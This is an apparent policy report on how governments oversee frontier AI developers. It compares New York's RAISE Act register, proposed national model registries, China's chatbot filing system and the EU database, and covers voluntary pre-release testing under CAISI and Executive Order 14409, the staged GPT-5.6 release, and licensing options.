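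### Reporting how AI builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026). Under the group's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the government would set binding safety standards and update them regularly. The group argues that disclosure is needed because officials can't tell whether the standards still fit the most advanced models if only the companies know how advanced those models are.

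Under a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, each covered developer would report confidentially on how far it had automated its own research, every quarter and after any material change. Accredited private firms would check, under government supervision, that developers followed their safety frameworks. If these measures failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to stop a model's development, internal use or release.

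This proposal would fill two gaps in the state laws. The reports would go to the federal government, and they would cover how a company does its research even if its own assessment found no catastrophic risk. The extra report after a material change could also arrive well before the end of a quarter. But if the company decides which changes are material, the proposal has the same weakness as the state laws.

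The proposal appears to have drawn little public response so far, but an earlier criticism of a different federal plan also applies to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that nobody yet has the metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Without agreed metrics, each company could choose the figures that suited it.

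Companies already have some figures. According to Boston Global Forum, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems. Anthropic also asks each new model to make its training code run faster. The best result was about three times the original speed in mid-2025, and an unreleased model reached about 52 times in early 2026. Neither number measures how much of the research the AI is directing, since people could still be choosing every experiment. But a jump from three to 52 in well under a year would give an official good reason to contact the company, and under a quarterly reporting rule the official could have seen it while the model was still unreleased.

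## Registration: listing developers and models

An office that receives no report from a developer can't tell whether the developer had nothing to report or ignored the law. A register gives the office a standing list of the companies that owe it reports, so it can notice when one doesn't arrive, and a contact at each company to call when something goes wrong. If the list is public, outsiders may also spot a company that should be on it but isn't.

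New York's new AI register lists companies, China's lists services that the public can use, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk uses. Researchers have mostly argued for a register of the frontier models themselves. The closest legal equivalent is the list of systemic-risk models that the European Commission must publish, based on developers' notices.

### New York's register

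Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley. Its registration rules are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has a current "disclosure statement" on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This applies wherever the company has its headquarters.

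The state opened an online portal for these filings on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). As National Law Review describes the process, someone at the company sets up access to the portal, confirms that they may act for the developer, and submits the statement. It must contain:

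- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its major owners
- a first, second and third contact person

If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, that company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. This could tell the state about a foreign investor, or about one AI company's stake in another. A listed company has to name only owners with at least 50%, so most would have nobody to name. US securities law partly fills this gap, because it already makes investors disclose stakes of more than 5% in listed companies.

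Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or there is a material change to anything they reported.

If a company doesn't register, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and can also collect the fees it owes. The same daily fine applies to false information that the company fails to correct. The rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a full year of fines for not registering, $365,000, would be less than 0.1% of a covered company's annual revenue.

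The state might be able to seek a stronger penalty. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. A disclosure statement appears to be such a document, and under section 1428 the daily fine is in addition to any other penalty. The Paypers reported that when the portal opened, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

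The penalty clause covers anyone who runs a "large frontier model" partly in New York without filing, but the Act never defines that term. It presumably means a large developer's frontier model, though a company fighting a fine could dispute that reading.

Section 1428 gives DIGIT no grounds for turning away a company that files a complete statement and pays its share, so the ban on operating without a statement is not a licensing rule, although it resembles one. The Act imposes only financial penalties and does not let DIGIT order an unregistered company to switch off its model.

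DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The New York State Senate's text of the Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, but the exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. A journalist might therefore be able to get a company's list of owners from its disclosure statement, unless a general exemption in that law applies.

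### What a list of companies can tell the state

None of the items in section 1428 describes a model. If a registered company trained three frontier models in 2027 and released one of them, its entry could stay the same all year. DIGIT would learn about the released model from the company's public transparency report. It might learn about the other two from the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, if the company's assessments covered them.

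Under the renewal rule, a developer must file again if it sells a frontier model. But the statement doesn't have to name any models, so DIGIT may not know that the model existed or that the company has sold it.

The advantage of listing companies rather than models is that a company can be on the list before it has built anything new. If New York's register had existed in February 2026, Anthropic would have been on it when its staff started using Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks before the public heard of the model. DIGIT wouldn't have learned about the model from the entry, but it would have known whom to ask about new ones. It is less clear that DIGIT would have got an answer. The first contact person is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies, but section 1428 sets no deadline for replying.

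If a well-known laboratory isn't on the list, outsiders also can't tell whether it has broken the law. It may instead have had less than $500 million in revenue last year, have trained nothing above the compute threshold, or have no model running in New York. DIGIT could solve much of this problem by asking companies near the thresholds to confirm in writing that they fall outside the rule.

Smaller frontier developers don't register, although they have some reporting duties. DIGIT will therefore have no official list of them and no easy way to notice if one stops reporting.

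DIGIT may be able to fix some of this without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to allow DIGIT to ask for more than the listed items. Another section lets it consider extra reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. DIGIT could ask each company for a list of its frontier models, including unreleased ones, though a company might argue in court that the legislature chose to create only a register of companies.

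### Proposals for a register of models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly argued for registering models in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), published four months after GPT-4 was released. They pointed out that even the companies building large models could only guess what their competitors had. Under their proposal, developers would have to give the government a confidential description of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files.

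Hadfield and colleagues suggested that the United States start with a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow this without new legislation.

McKernon and colleagues worked out the idea in much more detail a year later. Their support doesn't count as independent, since Hadfield is an author of both proposals, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the second. They would collect the following:

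| Subject | What the developer would enter | What officials could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Basic details of the organisation | Finding whoever is legally responsible |
| Size | Number of parameters; compute used for training, retraining and post-training | Checking whether a law's threshold applies |
| Data | Amount, type and origin of the training data | Noticing, for example, a large amount of biological data |
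| Design | A general description of the architecture and the hardware | Checking whether the compute figure is plausible |
| Security | The standards that protect the model's key components | Judging how easily someone could steal the weights |
| Abilities | What the model does; how the developer tested it and the results | Choosing which models to examine |
| After release | Whether the model is open source; how the developer monitors its use | Knowing whether anyone could still withdraw the model |

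A developer that publishes a good system card already discloses some of this, but a register requires every developer to answer the same questions in the same format, so officials can compare models and see how the field is changing. McKernon and colleagues also want to link the register to a database of incidents. If several companies reported similar failures, officials could look up the models involved and see what they had in common.

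To limit the paperwork, developers could register similar models as a family. They would keep full details up to date only for the most capable model on each measure.

#### Timing

Both proposals focus on models that people outside the company can use. McKernon and colleagues would make developers register a model before public deployment, but it is unclear whether giving selected partners access to Mythos Preview would have counted. If it did, Anthropic would have had to register the model by 7 April 2026, and if not, it might never have had to. Either way, the register could have had no entry for the model during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had access to it.

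A law could fix this by requiring developers to open an entry when training starts and fill it in as they learn more. They could give their name, the planned compute and the hardware on the first day, and add test results later. This would be more work than completing the entry once, but developers already estimate the compute for their EU notices.

#### Making customers check

The most distinctive part of both proposals is that they would enforce registration through developers' customers. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A bank that wanted to buy access to a new model would ask the developer for proof of registration and, if there was none, would have to go elsewhere. The developer would lose sales at once, without any official having to find out about the model and take the company to court. McKernon and colleagues rely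 mainly on the same approach, with fines set as a percentage of annual turnover as a backup.

This seems a much stronger incentive than New York's $1,000 a day, at least for a company that sells its models. It wouldn't affect a model with no customers, the case that most worries Stix and colleagues. Customers would also need a way to tell whether a model was registered. Both proposals would keep most of the register confidential, to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous training techniques from spreading, so the office would have to publish a bare list of names or give developers a certificate to show customers.

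### Registers in other industries

Hadfield and colleagues point out that corporations, securities brokers, companies that handle civilian nuclear material and laboratories with dangerous pathogens all have to register. McKernon and colleagues describe several American registers that ask for very different amounts of information:

- Food: a company that handles food for American consumers gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its name, address, contact details and the categories of food.
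- Medical devices: a company registers its premises with the FDA, lists its devices and says what it does with them. Another database identifies each device by a unique code, with its product name, model and version.
- Nuclear material: a register kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes products that contain such material, including their design, radiation safety and limits on their use. The commission also inspects manufacturers regularly.
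- Dangerous pathogens and toxins: a laboratory tells the Federal Select Agent Program which ones it will handle, who can reach them and how it secures them. Officials inspect the laboratory and run background checks on key people.

New York's register is most like the one for food companies, though it requires more information about owners and none about products. The medical-device system looks like a better template for frontier AI because it lists each company and each of its products. When a device fails, the FDA can look up the exact version and whom to contact.

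The comparison with pathogens gives less support to those who want registration to stay light. A laboratory that must pass inspections and background checks is in a similar position to one that needs a licence, whatever the programme calls it. Inspectors also know what secure storage for pathogens looks like, whereas McKernon and colleagues accept that tests and safety standards for AI are still immature. They would therefore leave both standards and licences out of the register for now.

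### China's filing system

China announced a national register of algorithms in 2021. According to McKernon and colleagues, it covers algorithms that generate content or can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must submit basic information and a self-assessment within ten days of publishing these algorithms. A company can therefore launch before filing, so this part of the system works much like a notice.

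China has applied a stricter procedure to generative AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for such services took effect. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public first tests it and writes a security assessment. It submits the test results and the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews them and passes the case to the national office. If the national office accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list with a filing number.

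TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out the tests. The company needed at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Reviewers drew 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

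These tests mostly concern what a chatbot writes. A service could pass without anyone finding out whether its model can break into a computer network. McKernon and colleagues say China's register is mainly meant to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption, so the tests probably don't check for much else.

The Cyberspace Administration had counted 346 filed services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier, and the list has grown since. The March figure alone is more than ten times the number of models that Epoch AI has found above the EU's compute threshold, because the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of model size.

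In China, a filing works as an approval in practice, although in law it is supposed to be lighter than a licence. A company waits for the authorities to accept its filing before it opens a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone at the end of August 2023, once it had official clearance. The procedure doesn't cover a model that a company only uses internally or offers abroad. Officials therefore wouldn't learn about an unreleased frontier model from the register, but the Chinese government may well have other ways of finding out.

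### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act's database of high-risk systems includes systems based on their use, though people sometimes mistake it for a register of powerful models. McKernon and colleagues list critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration among the uses that count, and describe the database as mainly a directory of contacts. The Act sets out its safety requirements for these systems elsewhere.

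A company that builds an exam-marking program on another company's frontier model would have to register the program, but the model's developer wouldn't have to register the model in the same register. A much simpler exam-marking program that uses no frontier model would also have its own entry. New York City has kept a similar register since 2019. It lists each algorithm that a city agency uses, its purpose and when the agency started using it.

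Hadfield and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that a draft of the EU's AI Act would put the details of foundation models in a public database. They preferred a confidential register because developers might have legitimate commercial secrets to protect. Under the final Act, developers of systemic-risk models notify the Commission instead.

| Register | What it lists | When the entry is due | Who can see it | Can it keep a product off the market? |
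|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a change | The public sees the names | Unregistered companies may not operate, but the penalties are only financial |
| Hadfield and colleagues (proposal) | Large generative models | Before anyone may deploy or use the model | Government | Yes, because using an unregistered model would be illegal |
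| McKernon and colleagues (proposal) | Frontier models | Before public deployment, with checks twice a year | Mostly government | Yes, because customers could use only registered models |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | Before launch, in practice | The public sees the list of services | Yes, if officials don't accept the filing |
| EU database | High-risk systems, by use | Before the system goes on the market | Mostly the public | The Act's separate safety rules can |

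### Objections to registers

#### A register soon goes out of date

McKernon and colleagues chose two checks a year to keep the work manageable, but a developer that confirmed its entry in January could retrain the model in February and leave old test results on file until July. In 2026, six months was long enough for a model to fall well behind its successors.

The objection applies to some fields much more than others. A company's contacts and owners change slowly, and the record of how a developer trained a particular version doesn't change at all. Test results and safeguards go out of date quickly. A sensible rule would keep the twice-yearly check for the slow-changing fields and require an update whenever the developer releases a new version or finds a dangerous ability. New York already requires both renewal on a fixed date and updates after a material change, although its registration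 has no technical fields.

#### Small developers would struggle with the paperwork

Hochul worried about the burden on developers when she first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She wrote that the bill as drafted would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version leaves small developers out of the register. Businesses that only buy AI products don't count as frontier developers.

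For the companies that remain, filling in names and addresses is easy, but the fee may be a burden. Large developers pay the state's costs of administering the Act in "pro rata shares", and section 1428 doesn't specify what the shares are in proportion to. If running the law cost $10 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. That would be negligible for a company as large as Google but up to 0.2% of revenue for one just over the $500 million threshold, so shares based on revenue would be fairer.

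A register of models would take more work, especially if every country had its own. McKernon and colleagues want governments to ask for the same information, and perhaps to accept each other's registrations.

#### Dishonest developers won't register

Hadfield and colleagues expect that most of the people who comply will mean no harm, and write that the register is valuable partly because it shows who is avoiding it. A company that trains a very large model without registering has broken a simple rule, so investigators have a reason to look at it before it has hurt anyone. But they first have to find the company some other way, because it isn't on the register.

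#### Registration could lead to control

Some people fear that a government with a list of models will soon want to decide which ones may exist. McKernon and colleagues say they don't intend the register as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also say it could make it possible to enforce licences, limits on access to the most powerful models and mandatory off switches. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundational step where the public wants licensing. The critics are therefore right that a register makes later controls easier, but its supporters see this as a benefit.

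The Carnegie proposal's penalties for inadequate or deceptive disclosure include removing a model from the register, which deserves more suspicion. Since using an unregistered model would be illegal, removal would shut the model down. An official who disliked what a chatbot said about the government could call its developer's description of the training data inadequate to justify removing it. China's system shows how a filing requirement can become a way to control what chatbots say.

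A legislature could guard against this by making a registration valid as soon as the developer files the required items, limiting the office to checking that they are complete, and requiring a court order before the office removes a model. New York's law nearly meets the first two conditions, but DIGIT can decide what a complete statement contains, which leaves some room for abuse.

#### Open-weight models would suffer most

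A ban on using unregistered models could do real damage, because it would in effect ban any large open-weight model whose developer didn't register. The developer may be in another country and have no American customers to lose, so it has little reason to register. An American university that downloaded the model would then be breaking the law, even if the model was harmless.

The proposals don't deal with this case in detail. A government could let whoever hosts or uses an open-weight model register it by submitting the published facts about its size and training and a contact at the host. It could also apply the ban only to companies that sell access. Neither change would stop someone from running a dangerous model on their own computers, but that person would probably have ignored the ban anyway.

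## Access before release by agreement

Somebody has to test a model to find out how good it is at hacking, because an entry in a register can't show officials that. The US and British governments test models before release, under agreements that no law requires developers to sign.

### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements, each a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. In return, it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

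Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the current terms, which allow CAISI to test models in classified facilities and specialists from other agencies to take part. In a classified setting, testers can presumably try a model on attack methods they couldn't show to the company's staff.

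Neither announcement gives the length of a test. CAISI had completed at least 40 assessments by May, or about two a month since the first agreements. But the total appears to include models that were already public, and NIST doesn't break it down.

The British arrangement is just as informal. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models. The British government has since signed memorandums with several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memorandums with these two also cover matters such as using AI in public services, and they don't legally oblige either company to hand over a model.

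UK AISI often publishes what it finds, as it did with Mythos Preview. CAISI used to publish too, and in late 2024 the two institutes issued joint reports on their tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses, according to the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

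In April the center's new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though many people still call it CAISI. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more money and influence.

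### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump called off a signing ceremony for an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity at the last minute. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft reportedly asked developers for access to their most capable models 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June set the period at no more than 30 days.

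*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a review process, in consultation with the White House and NIST. They first had to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.

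The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

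Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as the time before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else gets it.

Only hacking ability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

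The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This offers developers limited reassurance, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. A month later the order gave the most important decision to an intelligence agency and only a consulting role to NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and left unclear who would do some of the technical work. It also warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too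 narrow or the review was too short.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this process in June 2026, before the framework existed. OpenAI had begun discussing the release with the administration before the export-control order against Anthropic, and the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Two days before the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard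 Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it opened the model to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company would send customers' names to the government, which would respond with feedback. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials approved customers case by case, but their criteria were unclear. The restricted period lasted about two weeks.

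Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was good at hacking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench benchmark while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested Sol on the code behind two major web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" level on its scale of cyber danger.

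The restriction also covered Luna, a smaller model, and Terra, a cheaper one that OpenAI described as about as good as its earlier GPT-5.5. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether officials thought all three models were dangerous or treated the launch as a single package.

The administration reportedly hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. It does not appear to have published anything it learned in those two weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made anyone safer. OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others, and said it should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI accepted the delay because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

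The procedure differed from the order in two ways. The request came from White House offices that have only a consulting role under the order, although the NSA may have been involved behind the scenes. And the two-week wait came after the release to trusted partners, the stage for which the order sets no time limit.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also didn't disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using them.

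A few days earlier, Hess (2026) had written in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unknown how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary. Because the document was finalised in private, people outside the process still had no answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework concerns the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but the order had already made that clear.

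*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only large companies have read the framework and that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House still had not released it.

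Nothing suggests that this had changed by early December. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The White House accord of September added promises about outside auditors but did not make the review process public. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act, a bill that would require approval before each release, would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If they are right, officials are still deciding when powerful models may be released, under rules that only some of the affected companies have seen.

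### Questions a developer should be able to answer

De Mooy accepts that a government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects to a review that depends on White House discretion. She proposes judging the framework by whether developers, their customers and members of Congress can answer basic questions about it.

#### Is the model covered?

A developer can't work out alone whether its model meets the threshold, because the tests are classified and the threshold is secret. It can ask officials, and the order directs them to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". This may be enough for OpenAI, which already talks to the White House. A start-up with no security-cleared staff might not know whom to ask, or might not be allowed to read the answer.

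De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before the end of a training run whether its model will face review. She points out that US export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance at which the rules applied, and kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish a compute threshold or a list of the hacking abilities that trigger a review. Foreign governments would learn a little about what worries the NSA, and some developers would design models to fall just short of triggering a review, but publishing the criteria would not reveal the tests.

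The Federation of American Scientists objects instead that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes using research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

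#### When does the clock start?

The order counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. It asks for access "up to" 30 days before that day, which sets no minimum. A developer that gave officials access only two days before would arguably have complied.

It is also unclear which version of the model starts the period of early access. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 June and continues post-training until it releases the model to partners on 1 July. The agency will have spent June testing a different version from the one the partners receive. The framework could require the developer to hand over later versions too, perhaps with a few extra days for each major change.

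The length of the GPT-5.6 review depends on when it began. OpenAI's customers waited two weeks from the limited launch, but the review took at least four weeks if it began with OpenAI's first discussions with officials about the release.

#### What happens when time runs out?

On a literal reading, the developer can release the model while officials are still asking questions, because the arrangement is voluntary. But this isn't explicit in the order, and few companies would want to do so after the events of June.

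De Mooy wants a fixed maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She would also limit the results of a review to five: release, release with conditions, release to a limited group of users, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The government would have to give written reasons for each decision.

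Under a firm deadline, an understaffed agency could fail to finish its review, and a dangerous model would then be released by default. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Even so, a single extension with a written reason would be better than a review with no end date, because a company can plan for it and Congress can count how often the government uses it.

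#### Can the developer appeal?

The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. In theory a developer doesn't need one, since it can ignore the government's opinion and release the model, but in practice a company in OpenAI's position could only negotiate with the officials who had made the request.

De Mooy would give developers a written explanation of any restriction, clear steps for getting it lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Drug companies, aircraft makers and exporters already have such rights. She would let the government black out only what is really secret.

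Customers are in a worse position than developers. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria for approval. A small security firm that officials leave off the list may lose work to a competitor that is on it and, unlike a developer, has no agreement with the government to renegotiate. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An excluded firm could then at least argue that it qualifies.

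### The case for voluntary access

A government can arrange voluntary access quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their American agreements 16 months before California's reporting law took effect, and Congress still hasn't passed a reporting law. Hashim and colleagues consider the proposed SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills now before Congress, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law. Officials and developers can also rewrite an agreement when the technology changes. NIST says the parties drafted the May agreements with this in mind.

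Officials learn far more from using a model with its safeguards off than from a notice that may contain little more than a compute figure. A developer has some reason to give government testers generous access, because they may find a weakness before a criminal does. If the law required the same access, a company's lawyers might advise it to provide only what the law specified.

Companies may see other advantages to taking part. The Congressional Research Service expects closer cooperation with defence and civilian agencies, but says companies could face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. De Mooy suggests that the government could let companies advertise that a model has passed the 30-day review. Customers such as banks might value that if they knew what the review involved.

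### The case against it

When access depends on agreement, a developer can refuse it, and Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly refused UK AISI access in September 2026. Governments can also weaken an arrangement, as the reported order to stop publishing CAISI's assessments shows.

US developers may now find it harder to refuse than British officials would suggest, mostly because they fear the consequences. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later became a critic of it, said in Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. This pressure makes access more reliable while the pressure lasts, but it also removes much of the advantage of a voluntary system, because a company that feels it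 has no choice may be as guarded as one under a legal duty.

Companies already involved in the process have an advantage. OpenAI could discuss its release with a cabinet secretary and help shape the framework. A smaller developer that hasn't read the framework can't prepare for the tests or tell investors how long a review might delay its product. The large companies may not have asked for this advantage, and OpenAI did call for a repeatable process for future releases. But they gain more experience with the rules the longer the framework stays secret.

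The arrangement fits open-weight models badly. A developer that sells access to a model can start with a few trusted partners and widen the group later, as OpenAI did, but one that publishes the weights can prevent mistakes only before release. This makes review more valuable for open-weight developers than for the ones the administration consulted. What they should do if a test goes badly is also less clear, because approving customers one by one would mean not publishing the weights.

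Most foreign developers have no reason to take part. A Chinese company would be handing an unreleased model to American intelligence agencies, and no American official could promise it much in return. If the company publishes the weights, CAISI can download and test the model, but so can everyone else, while an American competitor might still be waiting for permission to sell something less capable. Any national review, voluntary or not, has this drawback. A review is easier to justify when it lasts two weeks and finds flaws the developer can fix than when it has no fixed end and officials never tell the public what they found.

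## Licensing: permission before training or release

A developer can decline a voluntary review, but under a licensing rule it could not legally train or sell its model without one, so officials could insist on answers first. Guha and colleagues give the example of vaccines. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the FDA extensive information about the vaccine, its manufacturer, the studies behind it and the draft label, then wait while the agency reviews the information and, in some cases, inspects the factory.

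### What a licence adds to a notice

A licensing rule makes it an offence to train or release a model without a licence, whereas a developer that breaks a reporting law has usually only failed to file. For example, a large developer in California that releases a model without the required report risks a fine, but the model stays legal.

A licence also gives the developer a good reason to answer fully, because it has to wait for permission if its application is vague. A developer that only has to file a notice can carry on while the office chases it for the missing information.

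A scheme's official name doesn't always show whether it is registration or licensing. Guha and colleagues describe registration as a box-ticking exercise compared with licensing, where officials review each case before deciding. But the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one, and China's filing procedure for public chatbots also works as an approval process.

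As with a register, officials would still need some other way to find a developer that never applied.

### Licensing the company, the training run or the release

In the earlier example, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model settles its plan on 1 January and trains the model from April to mid-May. In June it finds that the model is very good at hacking, and it plans to release the model on 1 September. A government could require permission at three points.

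The government could license the company before January. The company would show officials who owns it, how it protects its weights and how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Officials would check these claims and grant a licence on conditions, such as regular reports. The company could then train and release models without asking each time, but officials could withdraw the licence if the company broke the conditions. European banks already work under licences of this kind. However, officials might never examine the model that turned out to be good at hacking. They might also hesitate to withdraw the licence, because that would shut down the company's harmless products too.

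A licence for the training run would come between January and April. The developer would submit the planned compute, its security measures and an assessment of the risks. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making approval depend on protection against theft and on practices such as keeping a register of safety incidents. Officials would approve the precautions, since there would be no model to test yet. If the developer decided to double the compute with reinforcement learning, it would have to apply again unless the licence already allowed for that. The nearest precedent Anderljung and colleagues give is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights and must fly under restrictions.

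A release licence would come between June and September. The developer would submit its test results and safeguards, and government testers or approved outsiders would try the model. Officials could then approve the release, limit it to certain customers or refuse it. This is the best informed of the three decisions because the model exists by then. But the company's staff would have been using it since June, and a thief could already have copied the weights. A company that kept the model for its own use would never have to apply. Anderljung and colleagues therefore think that release licences alone may not be enough if models can cause large-scale harm, and that development licences could complement them.

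### Who has proposed licences

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the idea famous in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. It was unusual for the head of a leading company to ask for this, and some people were suspicious. He had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

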